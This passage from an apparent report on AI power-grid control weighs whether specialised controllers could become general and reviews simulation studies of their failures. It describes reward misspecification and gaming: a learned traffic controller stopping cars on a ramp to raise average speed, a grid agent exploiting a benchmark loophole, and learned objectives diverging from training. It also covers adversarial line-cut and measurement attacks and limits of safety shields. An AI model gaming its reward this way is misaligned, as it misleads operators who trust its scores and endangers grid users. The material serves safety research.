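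Engineers might not find every such fault in the reward formula. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how training could produce a network that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own that matches the reward only during training. A controller might learn to keep one line lightly loaded because this coincided with high reward in the simulator, and continue to do so on a real grid where it causes trouble. Such an objective would be hard to detect, but it would still concern lines and loads, because the network's training gave it nothing else to represent.

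### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) address the step that Omohundro leaves out, proposing that maximising reward could lead an agent to develop most or all of the abilities that people associate with intelligence. A simple goal can require many abilities if the environment is complicated enough. A robot rewarded for a clean kitchen would need to recognise dirty utensils, remember where they belong, predict future mess from conversations and encourage young children to make less mess. An agent that earns a point for each round pebble might eventually build a corporation to collect them.

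By the same logic, a controller rewarded for keeping the electricity supply uninterrupted could benefit from reading maintenance reports or persuading factories to use less power. If the hypothesis is right, a system trained on a narrow reward might not stay narrow.

But Silver and colleagues attach conditions that rule out most grid AI. The environment must be rich, ideally close to the natural world in complexity, and the agent must keep adjusting its behaviour as it gains experience. Only abilities that the environment repeatedly demands will emerge. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how quickly these abilities would emerge, and they accept that learning fails in some artificial environments.

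The main example given by Silver and colleagues is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. From this reward alone, it learned openings, tactics and large-scale strategy in Go, some of them new to human experts. When its developers applied the same method to chess, it learned chess skills. The example also illustrates the limits of learning in a single environment. Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment, and an enormous amount of successful training in it produced a system that excelled at Go but learned no other skills.

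A typical grid controller does not meet the conditions. Reward can only reinforce behaviour that a system is able to produce. A controller that receives voltages and power flows, and can only open and close switches, cannot learn to persuade a factory manager because it has no way to communicate with one. Engineers also fix the size of its neural network to suit a limited task and a fast response.

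Developers usually freeze a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they put it to use. The network may still carry some memory from one moment to the next, but it stops learning in the sense that Silver and colleagues require. Freezing is a limited safeguard, because large language models with frozen weights can still take up new tasks from instructions and examples. They can do this because they were trained on an enormous variety of material, whereas a controller trained only on switching was not.

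A utility might retrain its controller every month on records of the grid's operation. Silver and colleagues doubt that a system learning from such stored data can solve problems far beyond those the data already largely solve. They point out that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

Simple skills may also be enough to get nearly all the available reward. If a basic rule for relieving overloaded lines got 98% of it, more sophisticated abilities could add at most 2%, and improving forecasts slightly would be a much easier way to gain that than learning a language.

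Critics have attacked the hypothesis itself. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to its reliance on a scalar reward, meaning a single number. Most real decisions involve conflicting objectives, and adding them up with fixed weights can exclude sensible compromises. Suppose that three dispatch plans have these invented scores out of 10:

| Plan | Low cost | Safety |
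|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 10 | 0 |
| Safest | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced plan always scores 4, while one of the other two always scores at least 5, so the controller never picks the balanced plan, whatever the weights. Vamplew and colleagues add that a single number cannot represent some strict priorities, such as "safety first, then cost".

Vamplew and colleagues' point about adaptation matters more for generality. An agent that has only observed one reward signal has no basis for changing its behaviour when the reward changes substantially. A controller trained to minimise cost, for example, would have learned little about how to save fuel for a cold week. They prefer agents that learn about each objective separately, so that they can switch almost immediately when priorities change. Their paper gives only limited support to the view that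 specialised systems will stay specialised, because they agree that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation. They leave open whether it could also produce general intelligence, though they would consider that an unsafe way to build it.

*Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects the hypothesis more completely. It argues that reward maximisation cannot explain the behaviour that Silver and colleagues describe, and has been shown to work only in a limited class of applications. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines an older claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that people can express all goals as the maximisation of expected total reward. The paper works out the conditions a set of goals must meet for this to be true, and neither confirms nor refutes the claim outright. Sutton's claim concerns only which goals a reward can express, so even if it is true,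 maximising a reward need not produce every ability.

This dispute hardly matters for today's grid controllers. Even if the hypothesis in "Reward Is Enough" is correct, and maximising reward in a rich environment could produce general intelligence, a frozen controller with a few hundred switching actions would not meet the conditions, because it no longer learns and can do very little. The hypothesis would become relevant if somebody gave a continually learning controller email, market access and the ability to run software.

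### What a competent controller must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a diverse enough set of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, an internal representation that predicts how its environment will respond to actions. This holds for any architecture, even if nobody designed the agent to build such a model.

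The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can choose between at least two actions. The agent observes the state completely, and its policy is deterministic, so it always acts the same way in the same circumstances. The proof also assumes that the probabilities governing the environment never change and that the agent can reach any state from any other. The agent takes a goal as an input, which can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

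Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to a given next state, and let $\hat{p}$ be the estimate that somebody could extract from the agent's choices. Suppose that the agent achieves every goal of up to *n* steps with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance of success. Then

$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The extracted model is more accurate when the agent is more reliable or can achieve longer goals. Its error shrinks with the square root of the goals' length, so halving the error requires goals about four times as long.

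The proof relies on the agent's choices between pairs of goals. For example, reclosing a breaker after a fault might restore the line 80% of the time. The agent must choose between two goals for the next 100 attempts, at most *k* successes or more than *k*, and its first action commits it to one of them. An optimal agent chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 79 and "at most *k*" from 80 upwards. An observer who sees only these choices can work out that the probability is about 80%, so the agent must contain that information. An agent that makes some mistakes will switch at a slightly different *k*, which causes the error in the estimate.

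For an event with a true probability of 0.5, an agent that reaches 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 steps must encode a model with an error of at most about 0.11. For goals of up to 5,001 steps, the maximum error is about 0.01.

For a rare event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, however, the error limit at 51 steps is about 0.007, almost seven times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues observe that imperfect agents do not need to learn low-probability transitions at all. On a power grid, these transitions include many of the events that start or extend a cascade of failures. A controller could therefore pass demanding tests even if its model was badly wrong about the emergencies in which its mistakes would do the most damage.

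The theorem's requirement that an agent be competent at every goal is strict, and Richens and colleagues tested agents that did not meet it. They trained the agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for any of them. The researchers could still extract a fairly accurate model of the environment, and its average error fell with the square root of goal length, as in the theorem. Because the environment was tiny, the experiment offers limited evidence about systems the size of a power grid.

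However, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract even partial information about the transition probabilities from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired next state, but not how likely that is. A relay that reacts to a short circuit is close to this case. A controller that plans a day of battery charging has to coordinate many steps, so the reasoning behind the main theorem is more relevant to it. The theorem does not cover load forecasters, because they choose no actions.

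### A model of the grid

Applied to a grid controller, the theorem would imply that the controller contains a model of the grid. "General" in the paper's title means able to achieve many goals within one environment. If that environment consists of breaker positions, voltages and power flows, the model predicts how switching breakers changes them. The model need not include people, computers or the controller's own off switch.

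Many grid controllers don't meet the theorem's conditions. A system trained to maximise one fixed reward takes no goals as input, so nobody can offer it the bets the proof depends on. Transition probabilities on a real grid also change as utilities add lines and power plants. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, which the agent might not use for planning.

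The theorem implies that an accurate world model can, in principle, support good decisions for any well-defined objective in the same environment, without further training. Richens and colleagues see this as a possible explanation for unexpected abilities in large models. For a controller that can handle diverse grid goals, these objectives include overloading as many lines as possible, which would make a stolen controller useful to an attacker, although its knowledge would still be limited to the grid.

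Grid operators never see the true state of the whole grid, since some sensor readings are wrong or missing. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent observes only partly and to agents that choose some actions at random, provided δ is below one half. The result covers even an agent for which every state looks the same. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline, so the agent can move at random until the required situations have occurred often enough, and it only has to know which of two bets is more likely to succeed.

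This works because the goals refer to the true state of the environment. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent might be optimal without knowing the true probabilities. A working grid controller is closer to the second case, since its reward normally comes from sensor readings and estimates.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, examines goals about future observations and requires good performance only on average. Under partial observability, such performance requires memory, though it does not by itself reveal the hidden dynamics. For example, two moments on a grid might produce identical sensor readings, even though a transformer has been overloaded for an hour in only one of them. If the right action differs between them, a controller with no record of the past hour will get at least one of them wrong. Nayebi also explains why such results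 cannot show that a specialised system has broad knowledge. No theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals".

Two other papers from 2026 describe knowledge that is narrower still. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that agents competent at a limited set of intended outcomes must encode a partial world model, covering the actions relevant to those outcomes. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent of a common type will always fail badly at some goal if the goals can be long enough. They conclude that real agents understand their environments in pieces, and they offer a way to certify one transition at a time. For a certified transition with true probability $p$, the error is at most

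$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta\,p(1-p)}{1-2\delta}$$

With the earlier figures of 51 steps, 90% of the best success rate and a true probability of 0.5, this comes to about 0.04 instead of 0.11. Lu and colleagues' method could suit grid engineers, who care more about a few critical switching actions than about average performance. But it uses the true probability as an input, so engineers could apply it only where they already had a trustworthy simulator or a long operating record.

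These results set a minimum for what a competent agent must know, but an agent could always know more, so they don't rule out a specialised system becoming general on its own. They do remove one reason to expect it, because running a power grid excellently doesn't require knowledge of anything else.

### Widening by developers

General knowledge can come from a narrow training task if the training data are broad enough. Language models are a precedent, since predicting the next piece of text sounds as specialised as predicting tomorrow's electricity demand. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that their training text contains extensive descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so a model that learns to predict it may implicitly learn how the world works.

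Records of electricity demand contain much less information than the text used to train large language models. They reflect weather, working hours, holidays and televised football matches, but do not describe them. A forecasting model can learn that demand falls on certain days without learning what a holiday is. Training a larger network on more of the same records should improve its forecasts, but there is little reason to expect the network to learn to write code.

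Zhu draws a similar distinction between modelling one narrowly specified system and learning knowledge that is useful across diverse environments and tasks. In the mathematical version, the goal of training is the highest average reward over a range of environments and a range of tasks, and developers can widen either range. If every environment is a power grid and every task is a grid calculation, training can at best produce a system that is general within power engineering. Experiments would be needed to show how far existing grid models have moved even in that direction.

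Extending a controller to new grids is harder in one respect than giving it new tasks on the same grid. Richens and Everitt showed that agents able to adapt to enough changes in their environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues compare that result with their own later theorem and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than taking on new goals in a familiar one. For example, the current through a power line and the line's temperature rise together. A controller that stays on one grid may need to know only this correlation. On a grid with a different climate and different cables, it would help to know that current heats the line and wind cools it.

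A specialised grid system could still extend beyond power engineering if developers kept adding new kinds of data. Weather maps would improve forecasts, and satellite images could show trees growing too close to lines. Maintenance reports, operators' logs and news would also help. Each addition would make business sense, but written text would change the system most because it describes the world outside the grid. However, a developer who wanted these benefits would probably start with an existing language model and add grid data to it, because that would be cheaper than expanding a load forecaster.

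Widening a system in this way would take large datasets, computing power and deliberate choices. Developers would therefore know they were doing it, but they might not know when the system had stopped being specialised. Aguirre's test, whether people can predict the range of things a system can do, would be more useful for judging this than the system's label.

### Specialised services or general models

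In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether general ability needs to belong to a single system. He described a future in which AI consists of many services, each with a bounded task. Together, these services could do everything people expect of a general intelligence, including developing new services, without any one of them being an agent with broad goals.

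A control room already looks a little like Drexler's picture, with separate programs for forecasting, state estimation and dispatch. A utility could automate most of the room's work by adding more services, without any component becoming general. This is reassuring about loss of control, since no single service would need to understand the whole operation. Accidents remain a concern, because many separate services can form the kind of interactively complex system that Perrow described.

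There is also an economic argument for specialisation. Given the same data and computing power, a thousand small specialised networks might outperform one large general model. They respond faster, cost less to run and are easier to test because each has only one job. Automated tools can now do much of the design and training, so building a thousand is no longer unrealistic. If this is right, companies will have little commercial reason to use general systems for specialised work.

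The argument is convincing for fast, repetitive calculations. Checking 10,000 components every 30 minutes takes 480,000 power flow runs a day. If a general model cost one cent per run, the checks would cost $4,800 a day, while a small network at a ten-thousandth of the price would cost 48 cents. These prices are invented, but a large gap is plausible. At one second per run, a single copy of the general model would also need almost three hours to finish each half-hourly check. A large general model would be far too slow for protective relays.

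The assumption of equal data is weaker. A specialised network has to learn its job mostly from data about that job, and there is very little data on grid emergencies. A general model can also draw on textbooks, accident reports and knowledge from other industries. Zhu gives this as a reason for building generalist agents, since learning from scratch by trial and error may be prohibitively expensive and developers often can't run cheap, resettable trials in the real world. A utility can't repeatedly black out a city to train a controller. It can use a simulator, but only for emergencies that the simulator represents correctly.

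General models also have an advantage where the work is varied. Control room staff constantly face small jobs, such as summarising alarms, comparing a procedure with last year's version or explaining an unusual price. Few of these jobs occur often enough to justify a dedicated network, even a cheap one. One general model could do them all, and adding another job would cost almost nothing.

Both sides may therefore be right about different parts of the job. A general model that needs 10,000 power flow runs can call a specialised program to do them and then read the results. This keeps most of the savings from specialisation. It also makes a combined system much more likely than a controller that becomes general on its own, because somebody can buy and connect a general model in far less time than a controller would need to develop general abilities, if it ever could. How well language models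 perform in this role has to be tested.

Combining specialised services with a language model also changes Drexler's picture. If the model decides which services to call, what to ask them and how to use their answers, one component has information about the whole operation. If the model can also pursue a goal over many steps, the collection starts to resemble the single agent that Drexler thought unnecessary. The specialised services would then provide the speed, accuracy and access to equipment that a language model lacks.

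An operator might not notice when a vendor combines a specialised system with a more general one. For example, a utility could approve a load forecaster, and the next year the vendor could issue a software update that adds a language model to select the forecaster's data and adjust its output. The forecaster itself would be no more general than before, so a safety review that examined only the forecaster would miss the change.

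## Simulation experiments on how learned grid controllers fail

Most of the evidence on how learned grid controllers fail comes from simulation, because no utility would let one cause real blackouts as a test. Much of it comes from one simulator, Grid2Op, which the French transmission operator RTE built and used for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Competitors submit a controller, usually called an agent, which runs a simulated grid in a closed loop. The first grid, in 2019, had 20 power lines, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The 2026 grid had 186.

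### How the simulator works

In *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe the 2020 competition they organised. Every five minutes of simulated time, the agent sees the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line, the power produced and consumed at every substation, and which lines are out of service. It can then do nothing or act in two ways. Switching changes how the grid is connected and costs almost nothing. Redispatch raises the output of some power plants and lowers that of others, which costs money.

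Most of the switching happens inside substations. Each substation has two busbars, metal bars that act as junctions, and the agent chooses which lines, generators and customers to connect to each. Splitting a substation between the two bars changes how electricity divides among the lines and can relieve an overloaded one. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) counts 55 possible actions at a substation with seven connected elements, and more than 65,000 configurations at some individual substations in larger grids.

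After each action, the simulator calculates the power flow to find the next state. A line that stays overloaded for more than two or three steps disconnects automatically, which can start a cascade. The run ends as soon as any customer demand goes unmet. This definition of a blackout is broader than the everyday one, since losing a single village is enough to end the run. It also rules out the real emergency measure of deliberately cutting off a few customers to keep the rest supplied.

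Competitors could write their own rewards for training. The one that Marchesini and colleagues use is typical:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The first part rewards the agent for every step that the grid keeps running. The second rewards spare capacity on the lines and penalises overloads, and the third subtracts the cost of redispatch and lost energy. The designers choose the weights α, β and η.

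In the 2020 competition, the organisers scored each simulated week separately. A controller scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that did nothing, and 80 for completing the week, with up to 20 more points for saving money. A team from the technology company Baidu, with no background in electricity, won both tracks. It scored 59 in the robustness track, where an opponent cut heavily loaded lines at random times, and 51 in the adaptability track, where the share of renewable energy varied.

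In nine of the 24 weeks in the competition's robustness track, every agent failed. Almost all of those weeks were in winter, when demand is highest. In the adaptability track, the seven unfinished weeks all had a high share of renewables, in some cases 32%, above the training data's maximum of 30%. This is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Learning also added less than the winner's success might suggest, since the runner-up in the adaptability track scored 49 with a rule-based program that simulated a list of 200 actions.

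### Cut lines and false measurements

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, took the winning controllers from two 2020 competitions and trained a second program to attack them by disconnecting power lines. They rewarded the attacker for reducing the controller's reward. It could attack only once every 50 steps, or about four hours, and could reach only about a sixth of the lines. The researchers also excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. Each run lasted up to 864 steps, or three days.

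| Controller and grid | Steps survived with no attack | With random line cuts | With learned line cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST agent, 14-bus grid | 813 | 343 | 160 |
| KAIST agent, 118-bus grid | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| Baidu agent, 118-bus grid | 864 | 104 | 7 |

On the larger grid, the learned attacks reduced both winners' survival time by more than 90% and usually caused a blackout with only one disconnection. Random disconnections reduced the KAIST agent's survival time from two and a half days to less than five hours. This result is more relevant to everyday risk, since storms and equipment faults also disconnect lines without anyone planning it.

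Pan and colleagues used a 36-substation, 59-line part of the standard 118-bus test system, so the name "118-bus" overstates the size of their grid. Only the adaptability track in 2020 used the whole system, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025).

The controllers are not to blame for the entire drop, because a grid that has just lost an important line is harder for anyone to run. Pan and colleagues did not test a human operator or a rule-based program under the same attacks, so their first experiment cannot show that learned controllers cope worse than the alternatives.

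Their second experiment shows that the KAIST agent could have coped better. They continued to train it while the learned attacker cut lines, a method called adversarial training. Afterwards it survived all 864 steps without attacks, 308 steps under random cuts and 333 under learned ones. The original agent had lasted 65 and 46 steps under these two kinds of attack, though in a stricter test that kept the worst of three runs. Since the grid was the same, better decisions must have been available to the original agent. But even the improved agent lasted less than two-fifths of the three days under attack. Training against random cuts alone helped much less, and the resulting agent lasted only 24 steps under learned attacks.

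An agent's competition score was also a poor guide to how well it would perform under attack. In another test, the KAIST agent scored 48 without an attack, and the third-placed agent from the same competition scored 3. When both faced an attacker that had trained against a weaker controller, the KAIST agent fell to −23 and the third-placed agent only to −7. A utility that bought the controller with the best score under normal conditions might therefore get the more fragile one.

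A controller can also fail on a healthy grid if its information is wrong. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) tested this by corrupting the measurements that reached a learned controller without changing the grid itself. On an L2RPN task, the controller's average reward fell from 202 to 42, a loss of more than 75%. Random noise of the same size reduced it only to 169. The percentage makes the failure look more significant than it is, because the controller was poor even with correct measurements, lasting an average of 18 steps, or 90 minutes. With corrupted measurements it lasted 5 steps.

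Chen and colleagues' other experiment, on voltage control, is more useful because it includes a conventional controller that plans with an approximate physical model of the grid. On a 39-bus grid with correct measurements, this controller and one of the learned ones performed almost identically, with average rewards of −1.41 and −1.42, where zero means no penalties. A large difference appeared only when the researchers changed the measurements by up to 5%, which lowered the conventional controller's average reward to −2.44 and the learned one's to −8.21.

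Ordinary sensor faults seem to be much less dangerous than deliberate corruption of the measurements. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a newer agent on a 14-bus grid. When a new random fault had a 20% chance of starting at each step, the agent survived about 95% as long as usual. A program that had learned when and how to disturb the measurements cut survival to below 30% of the usual time. This program changed only about 53 of every 1,000 decisions, compared with 34 for the heaviest random faults, so the timing of the bad decisions probably mattered more than their number.

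### Adversarial training, harder tests and safety shields

Researchers have since made controllers considerably better at handling lost lines, partly because the competitions began to include them. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) compared the top agents from a competition in which an opponent disconnected lines with those from a competition without one. The agents from the competition with an opponent did better both with and without attacks, so learning to handle attacks had not made them worse at ordinary operation. The best design in *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) completed 96.7% of test episodes that it had not seen in training.

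Scores like this depend heavily on the grid, the length of the run and the disturbances. To make comparisons fairer, Marchesini and colleagues worked with several grid operators to build RL2Grid, which tests standard learning algorithms under the same rules in month-long runs. On the 14-bus grid, one of these algorithms, PPO, kept the power on for 74% of the month. Adding a simple rule from operators' practice, to leave the grid alone while every line is below 95% of its limit, raised this to 99%.

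That success did not carry over to larger grids. On a 118-bus grid with maintenance and surprise outages, PPO alone kept the grid running for 4% of the month. The best version, which also used a rule for restoring the grid's original layout, kept it running for 28%, or a little over eight days. This was at the easiest level, where the agent had only 50 actions to choose from. Marchesini and colleagues limited training to 48 hours and did not test the specialised agents that win competitions, so these results are a starting point rather than the best the field can do.

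The researchers also tried to make an agent safer by adding limits on overloads and lost demand to its training. Even on the 14-bus grid, the agent controlled the system badly and broke the overload limit more severely than agents trained without these limits. Penalties during training may therefore not produce safe behaviour in use.

A runtime safety shield is a separate program that checks each action just before the controller carries it out and blocks those that look unsafe. Malik (2026) tested a shield that simulates the result one step ahead, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. Malik removed a line from a small grid and compared three controllers over runs of up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours. One of the controllers was hierarchical, with one layer choosing a general action and another carrying it out.

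| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading of the worst line | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Ordinary, with shield | 158 | 114% | 24 |
| Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the ordinary controller's survival but did not keep every line within its limit, and loading peaked at 114%. This is probably because the loss of a line had already overloaded others, and blocking a bad action does not remove an existing overload. The hierarchical controller's advantage must have come mostly from its own decisions, since the shield blocked only one action in every four runs. On a larger grid, every version lasted all 200 steps, including the one with no shield, so that test provides no evidence that the shield prevents blackouts.

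All of the top ten teams in both 2020 tracks already checked actions by simulation. Baidu was one of them, and Pan and colleagues' attacker later defeated its agent in seven steps. Such a check can predict the effect of an action on the grid in its current state, but not which line will fail next.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that checking actions in simulation is worthwhile. It describes a controller, entered in the 2026 competition, that has no learned decision rule. The controller uses physical formulas and optimisation to propose actions, simulates the promising ones ten minutes ahead and picks the best. In the final test it completed 189 of 208 weeks on the full 118-bus grid, despite surprise outages.

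The researchers then removed parts of the controller one at a time and ran each version on 764 other simulated weeks. The full version completed 706. One part was an existing optimisation program that adjusts generators, batteries and renewable output. On its own, this program completed only 70 weeks, fewer than the 152 completed by an agent that did nothing. But it was the most valuable part they tested in the full controller, which simulated the program's proposals before accepting them. Removing it reduced the total to 631.

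This is good evidence for the bounded deployment that Thapa and colleagues recommend. The checks were also fast enough, since 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds and the simulator allows five minutes.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding learned components. One did not measurably improve the score, another only matched their handwritten ranking rule, and a third did worse after training than before. They stress that these results apply only to the versions they tested, not to learned control in general. Still, a utility considering a learned controller should ask what advantage it would have over a program like theirs, whose rules engineers can read.

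### When the reward leaves something out

Part of that controller's success came from a loophole in the simulator, which cancels an attack on a region if any line the attacker could target there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore had their controller keep one such line disconnected in each of the three regions. Over the 764 weeks, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706.

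On a real grid, this tactic would give up spare capacity that the N-1 rule exists to protect, and it would not stop a storm or a saboteur. The researchers knew they were using a quirk of the benchmark and explained it. A reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for survival could discover the same tactic by trial and error, and its developers might see only that its score had gone up.

A high score can also hide smaller problems. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes simpler models trained to imitate a neural-network controller. The simpler models completed 59 of 100 three-week runs, while the original completed 37. But in one run that counted as a complete success, a model briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator permits short overloads, so the final score did not reflect the reduced safety margin.

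In these examples, the number that the controller maximises differs from what its designers want. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how the size of this problem changes as controllers become more capable. They used four simulated tasks (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game) and wrote nine proxy rewards, each of which resembled the true goal but left out or distorted part of it. They then trained neural networks, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and measured how well each did on both the proxy and the true goal.

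The clearest failure occurred in the traffic task, where a learned controller drives some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal included short average journey times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Controllers with smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged them.

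An invented example shows why stopping pays. Suppose that 20 cars are driving along the highway at 100 kilometres an hour, and letting one more car merge slows everybody to 90. The average speed is then 90. If the car stops on the ramp instead, the average of all 21 speeds is

$$\frac{20 \times 100 + 0}{21} \approx 95$$

The proxy therefore rises when the car stops, although its passengers never arrive. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports the same behaviour in a later study of the task.

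Five of the nine proxies led to worse results on the true goal. In four of those cases, networks up to a certain size behaved acceptably, but slightly larger ones adopted a different strategy. Testing a small controller would not have revealed what a larger one would do. More training and finer control over actions also made results worse in some tasks.

None of these networks needed general ability to cause the problem. The traffic controller observed only the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and as it got better at maximising its reward, the result for passengers got worse. A grid controller could likewise become more dangerous as it becomes more competent, without moving any closer to general intelligence. A utility that replaced its controller with a larger network trained on the same reward would therefore need to repeat the safety tests.

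The experiment has limits. The researchers deliberately chose faulty rewards, and four of the nine did no harm. In the video game, larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true goal. Engineers could also easily notice a car that sits on a ramp forever and correct the formula. But most of the proxies correlated strongly with the true goal, so a designer could check a reward against ordinary data and find nothing wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also tested automatic detectors that compared a new controller's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

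A faulty reward for a grid might be harder to spot. For example, an agent rewarded for spare capacity on the lines could create it by disconnecting customers. Grid2Op prevents this by ending the run when customers are disconnected. Wear on switches is harder to handle, because Marchesini and colleagues report that experts disagree about how often operators can switch equipment without damaging it. Engineers may know that the reward should include a penalty for wear but not how large to make it.

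### What the simulations cannot show

None of these survival figures can be converted into a yearly risk of blackouts. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' benchmark is deliberately far more stressful than ordinary operation (a grid with nobody controlling it failed in 612 of 764 weeks), and the researchers chose how often lines would fail. The results can still help engineers compare controllers and find weaknesses.

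Grid2Op also simplifies the equipment that determines how far a failure spreads on a real grid. It calculates a new steady state every five minutes and applies a few fixed rules for disconnecting overloaded lines. Real relays act within milliseconds and sometimes trip when they should not, and voltage and frequency can swing dangerously between simulated steps. A controller that keeps the simulated grid running could therefore fail on a real one because of events that Grid2Op does not model.

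The simulations are too pessimistic in some ways because they leave out human operators. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real operators do everything they can to prevent lines from overheating, whereas the simulator lets them overheat and then disconnects them. Tjhay and colleagues envisage an AI that recommends an action and predicts its effect, leaving a dispatcher to accept it, ask for more information or look for an alternative. Marot and colleagues also expect assistants rather than fully autonomous systems. A dispatcher might have rejected many of the actions that caused simulated blackouts, but these experiments cannot show how many, or how often a tired dispatcher would have approved them.

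The attackers also had unrealistic advantages. In Pan, Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker had full knowledge of the controller's neural network and could practise against it without limit. A real group would need to keep cutting high-voltage lines for days without being stopped. Tjhay and colleagues add that attacks would be less effective where attackers know little about the network and where there is strong security around operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment. However, keeping the controller's code secret would not be enough, because an attacker trained only against the KAIST agent still cut the third-placed agent's survival from 451 steps to 98.

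In other respects, the simulations make control easier than it would be on a real grid. Agents normally see the complete and correct state of the grid, the demand data are synthetic, and real transmission systems can be much larger, with thousands of buses. Safety checks are also easier in simulation, because they predict an action's effect with nearly the same equations that the simulator then uses to calculate it. Malik accepts that a real shield would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator. It would also have to start from the control room's estimate of the grid's state. A false reading that distorted this estimate could lead the controller to propose a dangerous action and the shield to approve it.

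## Experiments on how far grid models generalise

The reinforcement-learning controllers in the Grid2Op experiments each learned to run one simulated grid. Developers of grid foundation models instead want to train one neural network on many grids and reuse it on others. These models are the clearest current example of engineers deliberately making a specialised grid system more general. Tests on unfamiliar conditions therefore help show how general such systems are becoming and how safely operators could rely on them.

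### What the models calculate

A grid foundation model represents a grid as a network of buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. Its input includes numbers for each part of the network, such as local demand, generator limits and usually the electrical properties of each line. For power flow, the model outputs the voltage at every bus. For optimal power flow, it also outputs the lowest-cost combination of generator outputs that keeps the grid within its limits.

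To make training data, developers vary the demand, take lines out of service, shuffle generator costs and solve each resulting case with conventional software. The network learns to reproduce the solutions. Solving the cases takes a lot of computation. For *GENCO*, Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) spent about 3,600 processor-core hours on 196,000 optimal power flow cases for one 10,000-bus grid. A utility could avoid most of that computation if a model pretrained on other grids worked on the utility's own grid.

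A utility can apply a pretrained model to its grid with no further training (zero-shot use) or first train it further on solved cases from that grid (fine-tuning). Researchers compare both approaches with the "DC" calculation, a simplified version of power flow that engineers use for quick studies. Despite its name, the calculation is for grids that run on alternating current. It is fast and needs no training, but it gives no information about low voltages. A learned model that is less accurate than DC is of little use unless engineers need the voltages that DC leaves out.

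### GENCO, GridSFM and LUMINA

| Model | Main developers | Calculations | Grids used in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENCO | IBM Research and Hydro-Québec's research institute | Power flow, optimal power flow, state estimation | 100 pieces of larger grids, 100 to 1,000 buses each |
| GridSFM | Researchers at Microsoft and two US universities | Optimal power flow | 54 grids, 500 to 4,000 buses |
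| LUMINA | Argonne National Laboratory and partners | Optimal power flow | 10 grids, 14 to 13,700 buses |

GENCO has the broadest range of tasks, but its developers trained separate weights for each calculation. They call it "unified" because the three versions share a design. The largest version has 20 million weights, or parameters. On grids of 2,000 buses or more, the smallest version solved power flow 28 to 29 times faster than exact software and took about twice as long as DC.

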